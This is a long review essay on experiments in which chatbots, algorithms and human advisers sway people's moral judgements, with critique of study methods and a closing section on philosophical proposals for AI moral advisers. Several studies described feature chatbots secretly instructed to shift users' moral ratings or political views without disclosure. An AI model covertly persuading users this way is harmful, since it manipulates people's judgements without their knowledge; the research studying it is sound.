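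Physicians rejected unsafe doses at a high rate, but they may not reject bad moral advice as often. They could compare an extreme dose with the patient's blood pressure, their training and what they would normally prescribe. Eye-tracking showed that when the AI's advice was unsafe, they looked more at its screen but no more than usual at the patient's chart or monitor, so they probably noticed that the dose was far from what they expected. Doctors with firm views about rationing might notice unusual moral advice in the same way, but undecided doctors could not use a monitor reading to check whether a recommendation gave too much weight to a patient's children.

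Testing this would require cases where physicians agree on the medical facts but disagree on what to do. The dilemmas Chandak and colleagues gave American physicians would be a reasonable start, since the physicians were often divided. Researchers could show a random half of physicians a recommendation, measure everyone's estimates, then retest all the physicians on new dilemmas without advice.

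## Moral verdicts and arguments from chatbots

A chatbot usually answers a moral question with a verdict and some reasons, and the user knows that a machine wrote them. The verdict, the reasons or the source might each influence the user's judgement. Researchers have tested them separately in vignette experiments, where participants read short written cases. As in the kidney experiments, the cases state the important facts, so participants who change their answers have probably either changed their moral judgement or complied with the advice.

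### Advice from an algorithm trained on criminals

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2021), in *Zombies in the Loop?*, asked members of the American public to choose between a friend and a stranger. Participants imagined being a recruiter with one job to fill, a prosecutor deciding whose firm to raid, or an official with one place to give on a kidney waiting list. An adviser told them, without giving reasons, either that favouring the friend was ethically acceptable or that it was not. Participants then marked their decision on a scale from 0 (friend) to 100 (stranger).

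In three experiments with 1,593 people in the analysis, the researchers varied what participants learned about the adviser. In the table, anyone who marked a score below 50 counts as favouring the friend.

| Adviser | Favoured the friend when told it was unacceptable | Favoured the friend when told it was acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial person | 23% | 43% |
| Algorithm trained on impartial people's judgements | 20% | 34% |
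| Algorithm with an unknown basis | 21% | 32% |
| Algorithm trained on convicted criminals' judgements | 15% | 36% |
| Convicted criminal | 28% | 27% |

Participants ignored advice from the criminal but not from the algorithm that imitated criminals. Krügel and colleagues conclude that people trust AI too much, but participants may have assumed that nobody would put an algorithm into use if it gave bad advice. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, which slightly weakens the comparison. The researchers tested the criminal's advice after they had finished testing the algorithm's, and assigned people at random only within each round.

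Fear of blame probably does not explain these results, because the researchers told participants that nobody would learn whether they had followed the advice.

### Contradictory answers to the trolley problem

In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the same researchers asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023), they showed people one of these answers before asking them about the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the "switch" version, someone can divert it to a track where it will kill one person. In the "bridge" version, someone can stop it by pushing a large stranger off a bridge, which most people think is wrong.

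The experiment had 24 conditions, combining two dilemmas, two verdicts, two named sources (ChatGPT or "a moral advisor") and three wordings of each verdict. In the bridge version, 63% of participants thought it right to push the stranger after reading an argument for the sacrifice attributed to ChatGPT, compared with 25% after an argument against it. When the advice was attributed to a moral advisor, the figures were 72% and 17%. The effect was larger with the human label, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054). The advice also changed answers in the switch version, by about the same amount for both sources.

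The researchers recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. They had planned this exclusion, but it may exaggerate the effect, since people who paid no attention to the advice would be less likely to remember it.

Most participants (80%) said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. This figure alone doesn't prove that they were mistaken, because the 38-point gap between the two ChatGPT groups in the bridge version could arise if the advice changed the answers of only 19% of people in each group. The answers people said they would have given without the advice are better evidence. If those swayed by the advice had known it, these hypothetical answers should have been about the same whichever advice people had read. Instead they differed in the direction of the advice, and in three of the four comparisons by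 about as much as the real answers. Many people had apparently come to see the chatbot's verdict as their own.

Everyone in this experiment received advice, so it can't show whether the arguments for or against the sacrifice had more influence. *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) compared both kinds of advice with a control condition in nine dilemmas about sacrificing people. Advice to respect moral rules made people more likely to do so, while advice to aim for the best outcome had little effect. AI advice and human advice were about equally influential in all four of Wolff's studies.

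Krügel and colleagues changed only the label on the text, so their comparison does not show whether arguments written by people would have persuaded more. Readers may not easily tell human and chatbot arguments apart. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants who guessed whether a human or a language model had written a justification were right more often than chance but less than 75% of the time.

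### Whether reasons add anything to a verdict

ChatGPT might have influenced people because it gave arguments for its verdicts. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested this in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*. All participants judged the bridge dilemma. The researchers took one answer for the sacrifice and one against, and showed some participants the full text and others only the verdict. They preregistered their plan and analysed data from 1,269 people, about 160 in each of the eight conditions.

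| Named source | Advice | Thought pushing was right, after advice to push | Thought pushing was right, after advice not to push | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | with reasons | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT | verdict only | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral adviser | with reasons | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral adviser | verdict only | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

Verdicts without reasons had slightly more influence than verdicts with them, though the differences could be due to chance. An experiment of this size could have missed a small increase in influence from giving reasons, but probably not a large one.

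Participants found ChatGPT's advice more plausible when it included an argument, rating it 3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 3.29 without one. Those who followed reasoned advice also found it more plausible if they thought it came from ChatGPT (4.31) than from a moral adviser (3.79), although the text was the same. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people followed the advice first and justified it afterwards, giving ChatGPT's argument more credit because they could not point to its moral authority. But some people may have been willing to follow ChatGPT only if they found its argument plausible, which would also raise the average among its followers. Among all participants who received reasoned advice, whether or not they followed it, the ratings were closer, at 3.95 for ChatGPT and 3.76 for the moral adviser.

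In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (*Cognition*, 2026), Landes, Francis and Everett found something similar in three studies of everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns that it would sell for $300 online. British participants used a 100-point scale, from the selfish option to the altruistic one, to mark what should be done. The advice was four sentences written by GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model.

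In the first study, 189 people believed the advice came from either ChatGPT or a man with a PhD in philosophy. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 to 15 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. The source made no clear difference, although participants rated the philosopher more reliable.

The second study tested whether a chatbot's past performance affects its influence. The 490 participants first answered a dilemma, then tried a chatbot called AdviceAI, which the researchers had secretly instructed to be either helpful or useless. When one participant asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version recommended "daily interpretive dance sessions" and potted plants. AdviceAI then appeared to give advice on the original dilemma. Participants rated the useless version as much less trustworthy, but its later advice was no less influential.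 According to the fitted model, selfish advice moved people 17.6 points towards the selfish option whichever version they had tried.

In the third study, 663 people received selfish advice with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. The advice without reasons restated the dilemma to match the others in length. The absurd advice warned that laptops might become sentient and cited fortune-telling squirrels. People moved about 7 points towards the selfish option after advice without reasons and, judging by the combined average, about 10 points after advice with good reasons. They moved about 7 points away from it after the absurd advice.

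Landes and colleagues found no significant difference between advice with good reasons and advice with none. But the study was too small to rule out a gap of three points, which would be nearly half the effect of a recommendation without reasons. The reversal after absurd reasons is also uncertain. The researchers had not predicted it, and nobody answered the dilemma twice without advice, so some of the change might have happened anyway.

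Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and defer to it if it does. The results are also consistent with people reflecting more than this, because a verdict given without reasons can lead them to think of reasons themselves. Someone told to sell the laptop for more money already knows what an extra $100 would be useful for. The trolley problem likewise includes the main argument for sacrificing one person, which is that it saves five. These experiments therefore show that familiar reasons add little to a verdict, but not whether an argument that someone had never considered would add more.

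### A study in which reasons did matter

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* reports that an AI that explained its choices was about as influential as a human majority. Participants answered 18 moral dilemmas aloud, either after an AI or in a group with six other people, four of whom answered first. In 12 of the dilemmas, the answers they heard went against accepted moral norms. The AI was a set of recordings in a robotic voice, played by a hidden assistant. For some participants it gave only its choice, while for others it added a sentence or two about ethical principles. The AI had a much larger effect when it gave reasons (a difference of 0.80 standard deviations, usually considered large).

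Participants also wrote down their answers privately. In the group with a human majority, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, so people often went along with the others without agreeing. In the two AI groups, fewer than 3% differed. So people who followed the AI were probably not just saying what was expected, though they may have deferred to it rather than been convinced by its reasons.

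Reasons may have mattered here because the verdicts were strange. Some participants who heard a verdict without a reason assumed that the AI was badly trained, and a reason may have reassured people that the answer wasn't a mistake. That would fit the idea that people check whether advice seems good enough. But most people also think it wrong to push a stranger off a bridge, and in that case a verdict alone was enough to influence judgements.

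This study's small groups, of about 40 people each, and its unclear measure of conformity are also reasons to give it less weight. The paper defines conformity as closeness to answers "derived from the control group", but that group received no advice, so matching its answers would normally suggest independence. The larger, preregistered experiments are better evidence on whether giving reasons adds to a verdict's influence.

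### Agreeing with the verdict or with the reasons

People may want something different from an adviser than what changes their answers. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated agreement with a decision from agreement with the reasons for it. They used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people, then showed them three AI advisers' answers to eight everyday dilemmas. In one, a parent must choose between a promotion and time with the children. For a parent who puts family first, the advisers might argue as follows:

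| Adviser | Decision | Reason | Chosen as the one to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares both | keep the family time | being present is how you care for your children | 31% |
| Shares only the decision | keep the family time | you stay free for a bigger offer later | 29% |
| Shares only the reasons | take the promotion | the money is how you will care for your children | 40% |

Participants most often preferred the adviser that appealed to their values but recommended the opposite decision. Matching values alone cannot explain this, because the adviser that shared both their values and their decision was hardly more popular than the one that shared only their decision. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want to consider an alternative explained in terms they accept. However, the researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire. A parent who values family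 above achievement might still have wanted the promotion, so the adviser classed as opposing them would actually have agreed with them.

The preference for opposing advice disappeared when participants chose advisers for new tasks, such as replying to an apology or screening job applicants. Participants also became more reluctant to use any of the advisers as the AI's role grew, choosing none in 12% of cases when they would only consult the adviser and in 38% when it would act for them.

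The experiment measured which adviser people would choose, not whether the advice changed their judgement. In an earlier study of kidney allocation, Narayanan and colleagues found that people who disagreed with an AI were more likely to change their decision if its values resembled their own. Together, the results are worrying because an adviser that uses someone's own values to argue for the opposite choice may be both appealing and unusually persuasive.

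### Four explanations for following moral advice

People might follow moral advice because they defer to the adviser, because it relieves them of a hard choice, because it hints at what others find acceptable, or because the reasons persuade them. These explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Do good reasons add to a verdict? | Does the source matter? | What happens in new cases without advice? |
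|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | not much | yes, people follow advisers they trust | the person's earlier views return |
| Relief from a hard choice | no | no | the difficulty returns |
| A hint about what is acceptable | not much | yes, if some advisers seem to know better what others accept | similar cases may change |
| Persuasion by reasons | yes | not much | judgements change wherever the reasons apply |

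Krügel and colleagues favour relief as the explanation. They argue that a dilemma is unpleasant to think about and that any advice offers a way out, whoever gives it and however little they say. *Justification optional* (2026), the published version of their paper, is more cautious and says only that advice "might offer" such an escape. Relief fits the bridge results well, but it does not easily explain their own earlier experiment, in which people ignored the criminal's advice even though it offered the same way out. It also seems a poor explanation for the laptop dilemma, which few people would find agonising. Wolff also found that opposing advice changed decisions people had already made, when they presumably had less need of relief.

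In the *Cognition* studies, neither the philosopher's higher ratings nor the chatbot's useless earlier answers clearly changed how much the advice influenced people. This counts against simple deference, which predicts that people will follow the advisers they trust most. More of the results fit the idea that people defer to any advice that seems good enough. That idea is harder to disprove, though, because any advice that influences people can be said to have seemed good enough.

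The adviser in the friend-or-stranger experiments told participants directly what was "ethically acceptable", so some may have taken this as information about what others would accept. This might also explain why, in the second *Cognition* study, answers changed more after selfish advice (22 points on average) than after altruistic advice (15 points), as people may have wanted permission to be selfish. But most had started nearer the altruistic end of the scale, so they also had more room to move in the selfish direction. If participants took the advice as a hint about what the researchers wanted, following it would be compliance.

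The best evidence for persuasion comes from longer conversations. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with one of two chatbots, which argued either from moral rules or from consequences. The researchers measured two inclinations with a method called process dissociation, which compares harmful acts that lead to the best outcome with harmful acts that do not:

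concern for outcomes = share rejected when harm does not lead to the best outcome − share rejected when it does

commitment to rules = share rejected when harm leads to the best outcome / (1 − concern for outcomes)

Someone who rejects 90% of the first kind and 50% of the second scores 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 for outcomes and 0.50 / 0.60 = 0.83 for rules. If these shares rise to 96% and 56%, the outcome score stays at 0.40 and the rule score rises to 0.93. The two scores come closer to measuring how much weight a person gives to outcomes and to rules than a single answer to a trolley problem does.

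Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued for and left the other about the same. Afterwards the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their commitment to rules and 0.98 in their concern for outcomes. If people had copied a chatbot that rejected every harmful act, their outcome score would have fallen towards zero. It did not clearly change, which is some evidence against wholesale copying. But participants judged the same dilemmas they had just discussed, and no group received verdicts without arguments, so they may still have deferred to the chatbot in some cases. The shifts were still visible two weeks later, as were those in the smaller study *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*.

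*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) also reports substantial changes in moral judgement after a chatbot argued against people's answers, but does not compare the chatbot's arguments with human ones. A more direct test of persuasion would give some people reasons without a verdict and others a verdict without reasons, then ask everyone to judge new cases alone. If the reasons persuade people, the first group's answers should change in new cases where those reasons apply.

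### Why professionals may respond differently

Professionals have rules that the participants in these experiments did not. An official in charge of a transplant list would normally have to hand over a case involving a friend, so advice that it is acceptable to favour the friend would immediately look wrong. But rules leave many decisions about bail, triage and allocation to the professional's discretion. In those cases, a verdict without an argument would not look obviously wrong, and professionals might be as easily influenced as anyone else.

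Experience may partly protect people's judgements from the influence of AI advice. Chan and colleagues found no effect of AI feedback on people who had already made ten kidney choices, perhaps because they had settled on a rule. Wolff's participants had also decided before they received advice, but many changed their decision when the advice contradicted it. A rule that people have used many times may therefore protect them more than simply having an answer before they see the advice.

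Professionals also have to explain their decisions to patients, supervisors or appeal courts, whereas Krügel and colleagues promised their participants secrecy. Having to explain a decision could make someone examine the advice more carefully. It could also make reasons useful to someone who isn't persuaded by them, because a doctor can copy them into the patient's record. Researchers who measured only decisions might then find that doctors followed advice more often when it came with reasons, and wrongly conclude that the reasons had changed the doctors' minds.

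Landes and colleagues suspect that people may defer more in medical ethics than in everyday life, because the details are complicated and the outcomes uncertain. The Dutch triage simulation gives some support for this, since health professionals changed their decisions to match what they believed other doctors would do. By contrast, the algorithm with an unknown basis had little effect on people who imagined running a kidney list. However, only about 50 people received each kind of advice, so this result could easily be due to chance.

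## Whether the change lasts and whether users notice it

Most experiments on moral advice measure people's answers within minutes, so they can't show whether its influence lasts. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports that five-minute conversations changed moral judgements for at least two weeks, and that the effect grew over that time. The data support an immediate effect, but they don't establish that it lasted or grew.

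### Five minutes with a persuasive chatbot

Teng, Zhong and colleagues asked 53 young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong to rate eight kinds of misbehaviour from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one case, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. Participants also rated how much punishment the person deserved. They then talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the same event again.

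For four of the events, the chatbot discussed what had happened, with secret instructions to lower any rating above 5 and raise any rating below 5. For the other four, it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight events again. The table gives their average ratings of how wrong the events were. The chatbot had tried to raise at least one rating for only 26 of these participants.

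| Conversation | People | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a higher rating | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a lower rating | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Unrelated topic | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Views on punishment changed less. The chatbot had a modest overall effect on them straight after the conversation, but the researchers detected none two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, punishment ratings did not clearly change. Teng and colleagues point out that the chatbot's instructions covered only how wrong the act was, and that people may judge punishment separately. A judge might therefore pass the same sentence even after a chatbot persuaded them that a theft was less wrong.

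### Regression to the mean

The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and the ratings would probably have drifted that way without it. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Extreme answers are partly due to chance, such as a bad mood or a misread sentence, and the same chance is unlikely to recur the next time. If nothing else changes, and ratings are equally spread out both times, the expected second rating is

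average + r × (first rating − average),

where r is the correlation between people's first and second ratings. Suppose the average is 5.5 and r is 0.8. A first rating of 7.48 then leads to an expected second rating of 5.5 + 0.8 × 1.98 = 7.08, and a first rating of 3.19 leads to 3.65. On these assumptions, chance alone would explain more than half of the two-week fall in the high ratings and about a third of the rise in the low ones.

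The events with an unrelated conversation don't rule out this drift, even though their average rating hardly moved. High ratings tend to drift down and low ratings tend to drift up, so the two cancel out in the average.

A better check in the paper's supplement compares the persuaded ratings with unpersuaded ones that started on the same side of 5. Immediately after the conversation, the persuaded ratings had moved further than the unpersuaded ones, both among those that started above 5 (p = 0.045) and among those that started below it (p = 0.008). The immediate effect is therefore probably real, though it could be either persuasion or compliance.

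The supplement's two-week follow-up does not show that the effect lasted, because it compares later ratings with those given straight after the conversation, not with those given before it. Over the two weeks, the high ratings that the chatbot had left alone fell (p = 0.005), while those it had persuaded people to change stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues interpret this as persistence, but it means the gap between the two groups of ratings narrowed. Suppose the changed ratings went from 7.5 to 7.0 during the conversation and stayed there, while the others stayed at 7.5 that day and later fell to 7.0. The chatbot's effect would have disappeared, yet the data would show the same pattern.

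The paper does not report the right comparison, which would measure the change from before the conversation to two weeks later against matched ratings. For the low ratings, the change over the two weeks did not differ significantly between persuaded and unpersuaded events (p = 0.12).

The claim that the effect grew stronger comes from an apparent mistake in the effect sizes. The paper reports Cohen's d, which should be the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. It gives a small d of 0.18 for the chatbot's overall effect straight after the conversation, but large values of 0.7 to 1.6 for the changes in each direction. The printed figures appear to be the standard deviations. For example, the low ratings rose by 1.25 points on average, with a reported d of 1.576. Dividing 1.25 by 1.576 gives 0.79, which fits the reported p-value of 0.001, while a d of 1.576 would not.

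With this correction, the changes in each direction are between 0.5 and 0.8. The overall effect shrank from 0.49 straight after the conversation to 0.31 two weeks later. But the spread grew, as people's answers differed more from their first ones after two weeks than after five minutes.

Lyu and colleagues also reported effects two weeks later, and their design is less vulnerable to regression to the mean. Their two chatbots argued from opposing principles, and regression should affect both groups of users about equally if the groups started out alike.

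### Cadets who changed their minds twice

Advice might also lose its influence because someone later hears the other side. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied this with 62 American military cadets. For three months the cadets did command exercises with an assistant, which was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. They then considered an imaginary war with five options:

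| Option | Who dies | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all the soldiers, no civilians | 6 million |
| 2 | most of the soldiers | 6 million |
| 3 | a balance of soldiers and civilians | 5 million |
| 4 | most of the civilians | 5 million |
| 5 | all the civilians, no soldiers | 4 million |

The cadets first chose an option without advice. The assistant then recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, which favours option 5, and they chose again. Finally, it recommended minimising civilian deaths, which favours option 1, and they chose a third time.

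After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets (48%) changed their choice. The share was almost the same whether the assistant was a robot or a human, but the human group had only 21 cadets, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. After the second recommendation, 28 of those 30 changed again, and 16 of the 30 (53%) returned to their original choice.

Tossell and colleagues describe the other 14 cadets as having made a lasting change. But their figures imply that 13 of the 14 ended up protecting civilians more than they had at the start, in line with the second recommendation. Only one cadet ended up closer to the first recommendation than before. So for nearly all the cadets, any influence the first recommendation had did not last after the second.

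The researchers call this a "moral rebound", in which people return to their own values. The cadets may instead have followed whichever advice came last. Most of them already leaned towards protecting civilians, and everyone heard the two recommendations in the same order, so the result fits both explanations. Giving half the cadets the recommendations in reverse order would have helped to distinguish between the two explanations.

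The study also had no group that chose three times without advice, and Keswani and colleagues found that people often change such answers unprompted. Random changes are unlikely to explain most of the result, though, because all 34 cadets who changed their choice at the last step moved towards protecting civilians. The cadets had known the assistant for three months, but they made all three choices in a single task, so the study did not measure how long the effect of its advice lasted.

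### Errors that remain after the AI has gone

Experiments on factual judgements have looked more directly at what happens after an AI stops giving advice. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked participants to diagnose a made-up disease from images of tissue. Each image contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. The AI was right about most images but always wrong about one type, in which one particular colour outnumbered the other 60 to 40.

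In an experiment with 199 people, those who had the AI's help misclassified this type of image 35% of the time, compared with 6% for people working alone. After the AI was removed, the people who had used it still got 18% wrong, compared with 5% for the others. In the next experiment, the error rate fell only slightly after the AI was removed, from 37% to 33%.

The errors also spread to new cases. Some later images had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so participants couldn't use the rule to classify them. People who had worked with the AI classified about 2.9 of 5 such images in the direction of its error, compared with 2.2 for people who hadn't. Evidence can also fail to settle moral cases, but these participants were trying to identify a disease, and they may have taken the AI's earlier answers as evidence about what it looked like.

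Practising without the AI first did not protect people from its influence. One group classified 40 images alone and got 7% of the critical type wrong, then got 37% wrong with the AI. These participants were influenced even though they had a clear, correct rule and had already used it successfully, whereas Chan and colleagues had suggested that people who settle on a rule before receiving feedback are harder to influence.

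Something similar may happen to professionals. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians unintentionally changed their decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues think the clinicians had intuitively picked up the model's criteria. If those criteria were sound, the clinicians had learned something true. But a model's output can also reflect its designers' view of which errors matter more, and clinicians could absorb that view along with the facts.

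Influence of this kind can build up with repetition. In Glickman and Sharot (2024), *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants saw 12 faces for half a second and said whether they looked more sad or more happy on average. They then saw an AI's answer and could change theirs. The correct answer was "sad" half the time, but the AI answered "sad" about 65% of the time. Participants' first answers were "sad" 50% of the time before the trials with the AI and 61% of the time in the last block of those trials. They gave these first answers before seeing the AI's answer for the same faces, so they could not have been copying it.

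Participants who worked with other people's answers showed no such drift. The difference arose partly because the AI's answers were more biased and partly because people responded differently to something labelled as an AI. Participants changed their answer 33% of the time when an AI disagreed with them and 11% of the time when a human did.

Glickman and Sharot trained the AI on the answers of an earlier group who had chosen "sad" 53% of the time, and it exaggerated their slight bias. A system trained on public moral choices might do the same, as Freedman and colleagues' kidney algorithm did when it treated a narrow public preference much like an overwhelming one. If people who saw such advice every day came to agree with it, and designers then retrained the system on their choices, a narrow majority could become a wide one. Whether this would happen is uncertain, because people may have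 firmer views about who deserves a kidney than about faces they saw for half a second.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

All of that drift took place within an experimental session. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied influence over a longer period and in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot service and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever an opportunity arose in conversation. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

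Eight weeks of covert argument moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a proposal to pay every adult citizen $1,500 a month, this is equivalent to support changing by about 1 percentage point after the covert argument and about 21 points after the open conversation. The 1-point change could easily be due to chance.

One reason for the difference is that basic income seldom came up in the covert group. Four in ten users there never had a conversation that mentioned it, and the mentions were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open group. A judge who sees a risk score at every hearing would have far more exposure. More exposure did not produce a larger effect in this experiment, but even the users whose conversations offered the most chances to raise the argument heard it only about twice on average.

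Velez and colleagues planned to question everyone again four weeks later but dropped the plan because the covert effect was so small. It is therefore unknown whether the 21-point change lasted. An earlier trial of 4,423 users on the same service did follow people up. The chatbot gave some users only the case that social media is good for mental health and gave the rest a balanced account. The one-sided version moved views by 0.17 standard deviations during the trial, 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 after nine weeks, when the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero.

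Most of that effect was on factual beliefs, such as whether heavy use harms young people. Support for banning under-16s from social media did not clearly change, even during the trial.

Persuasion may also leave people less sure of a view without reversing it. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with an AI reduced people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days. The AI did not strengthen people's views even when it was instructed to. This is some evidence that a system matched to a medic's values would not make the medic more certain of them, although political opinions may change differently from triage priorities.

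### Whether people notice the influence

People are poor judges of how much an AI has influenced them. Most of Krügel and colleagues' participants denied that ChatGPT's advice had changed their answer to the trolley problem, and Green and Chen's participants reported no change in priorities after seeing a risk score. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people estimated how many dots were moving to the right, with help from an accurate algorithm and a biased one. They thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the biased one had worsened their own estimates as much as the accurate one had improved them.

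Teng and colleagues also conclude that their participants were unaware of the chatbot's influence, but their evidence for this is weak. Participants rated the chatbot about as likeable and convincing when it was trying to persuade them as when it was talking about pets. Someone could easily give such ratings and still notice that the chatbot kept defending the teacher with the ruler. The researchers did not ask whether participants had noticed the chatbot trying to persuade them.

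Velez and colleagues asked users whether the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Users in the covert group agreed slightly more than others, by 0.13 standard deviations, and were slightly less willing to recommend the chatbot. After the open conversation, the difference in agreement was 1.55 standard deviations. The open conversation also changed users' views most, so recognising an attempt to persuade does not prevent it from working.

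Noticing an AI's mistakes may not stop people from adopting them. In Vicente and Matute's last two experiments, 58% and 81% of participants said they had noticed errors in the AI's advice, yet the groups that had used it went on making the same errors without it. Several of the cadets with the robot questioned its moral understanding, and one wrote "I do not trust the morals of a computer", but the cadets with the robot as a group changed their choices as often as those with a human assistant.

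In no more than 8% of the explanations at either stage, the cadets said they were just following the assistant. Many gave the assistant's reason, that fewer people would die, as their own. Their explanations can't show whether they found that reason convincing or followed the advice and then used the reason to justify their choice.

### Who has shown a lasting moral change

No study described so far combines a retest on new cases weeks later without the adviser, a suitable comparison group, and a way to rule out a change in factual beliefs. Vicente and Matute found that influence carried over to new cases, but only on a factual task and within one session. The social media trial had random assignment and a long follow-up, but its effect was mostly on factual beliefs, and that effect faded.

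Lyu and colleagues come closest to showing a lasting change in moral judgement, because their two groups still differed in moral priorities after two weeks. This makes a lasting effect plausible for people who discuss 20 dilemmas with a chatbot that consistently argues one way. It is much weaker evidence about a doctor or judge who sees a score or a one-line recommendation during a working day. In Virginia, judges kept receiving a sentencing tool's advice for years, and its influence on their sentences declined.

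## Whether AI should improve or replace human moral reasoning

Evidence that a chatbot or a risk score can change someone's moral judgement doesn't show whether the change is good or bad. A doctor who stops favouring a familiar patient has improved by most people's standards, probably including the doctor's own. Philosophers have proposed several ways to use AI to improve moral decisions. Some would let machines make the decisions. Others would have a system apply the user's own principles, predict what the user would conclude if they were thinking more clearly, or only ask the user questions.

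### A choice at 3 a.m.

*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) reports a kidney surgeon's account of a call that woke him at 3 a.m. A donor had died in a car crash, and he had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would get the kidney. He was still groggy and had no time to read their charts.

Imagine a doctor in the same state with one free ventilator and two patients. Anna has a 10% chance of surviving without the ventilator and a 50% chance with it. Ben has a 30% chance without it and a 60% chance with it. Ben also has two young children, and the doctor has treated him for years. The doctor leans towards Ben.

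### Letting the system decide

The argument for replacing human judgement starts from the principle that people in similar situations deserve similar treatment, which human decision-makers often fail to provide. Magistrates in Harris County often disagreed with their colleagues about similar cases, and members of the public sometimes contradicted their own earlier answers about kidney patients. A computer can apply the same rule every time. If that rule is at least as good as the ones people use, letting the computer decide should be fairer.

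Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, trace this view to writers such as James Gips, who thought machines could reason better about morality because they would be impartial, consistent and free of emotion. Eric Dietrich went further and argued that ethical robots should replace humans. Lara and Deckers call any scheme that leaves moral decisions entirely to machines "exhaustive enhancement".

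A system that gives the ventilator to whoever gains most from it would choose Anna, whose chance of survival rises by 40 percentage points, compared with 30 for Ben. A system that gives it to whoever is most likely to survive with treatment would choose Ben. Both systems are consistent, so consistency can't show which is fair. A consistent mistake would also affect every patient, while doctors at least make different mistakes from one another.

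Lara and Deckers object that people don't agree on which moral theory such a system should follow. They cite an MIT survey of over two million people in which judgements about driverless cars varied significantly between cultures. Offering a choice of systems would not resolve the disagreement.

Lara and Deckers also argue that a computer can't be a moral agent, because it responds only to features that someone specified in advance. In their example, a man finds unfamiliar animals that look like mussels and decides to cook them. If the animals spoke to him as he was about to boil them, he might be moved to stop, but a computer looking only for similarity to mussels would carry on. Language models have weakened this argument, since they can respond to details that nobody listed beforehand. Lara and Deckers would still say that moral judgement requires emotional sensitivity, and a model's answers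 alone can't show whether it has any.

### Applying the user's own principles

Savulescu and Maslen (2015), in *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, start from the same disagreement over what makes an action right, but conclude that an AI system could adapt to each user and so preserve the variety of their values. It could monitor conditions that affect judgement, point out biases and advise on what to do. They argue that this would make users more autonomous by helping them overcome their psychological limitations.

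Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, argue that people often fall short of their own moral standards because they lack information or time, or because emotion distorts their judgement. Software could process the information without these limits, so its advice would help people do what they already think is right. The advice would always be conditional, telling users what they ought to do if they hold certain principles. Users could state their principles, choose a ready-made set such as a Catholic or utilitarian one, or answer questions that the system would use to work out their principles.

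Suppose the doctor tells the adviser to save as many lives as possible. Giving Anna the ventilator leads to 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.80 expected survivors, and giving it to Ben leads to 0.10 + 0.60 = 0.70, so the adviser recommends Anna. If the doctor had overlooked Ben's better chance without treatment, the advice corrects that mistake without changing the doctor's values. But if the doctor had entered a duty to put long-standing patients first, the adviser would have recommended Ben.

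Giubilini and Savulescu would limit what users can enter by adding "moral filters", chosen with the help of moral experts. For example, the adviser might refuse to give advice about killing. They accept that this would make the adviser unreliable in the rare cases where killing is justified. This limit could matter more often in intensive care. Whoever wrote the filter would have to decide whether taking a ventilator from one patient to save another is killing, as some people think, or fair reallocation, as others think.

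Users may also dislike what their principles imply. An AI might tell someone who enters a demanding utilitarian view to give away half their income. They could decide to give a third, or conclude that they aren't a utilitarian. Giubilini and Savulescu count this as a benefit because it helps people reach reflective equilibrium, where their principles and their judgements about particular cases fit together.

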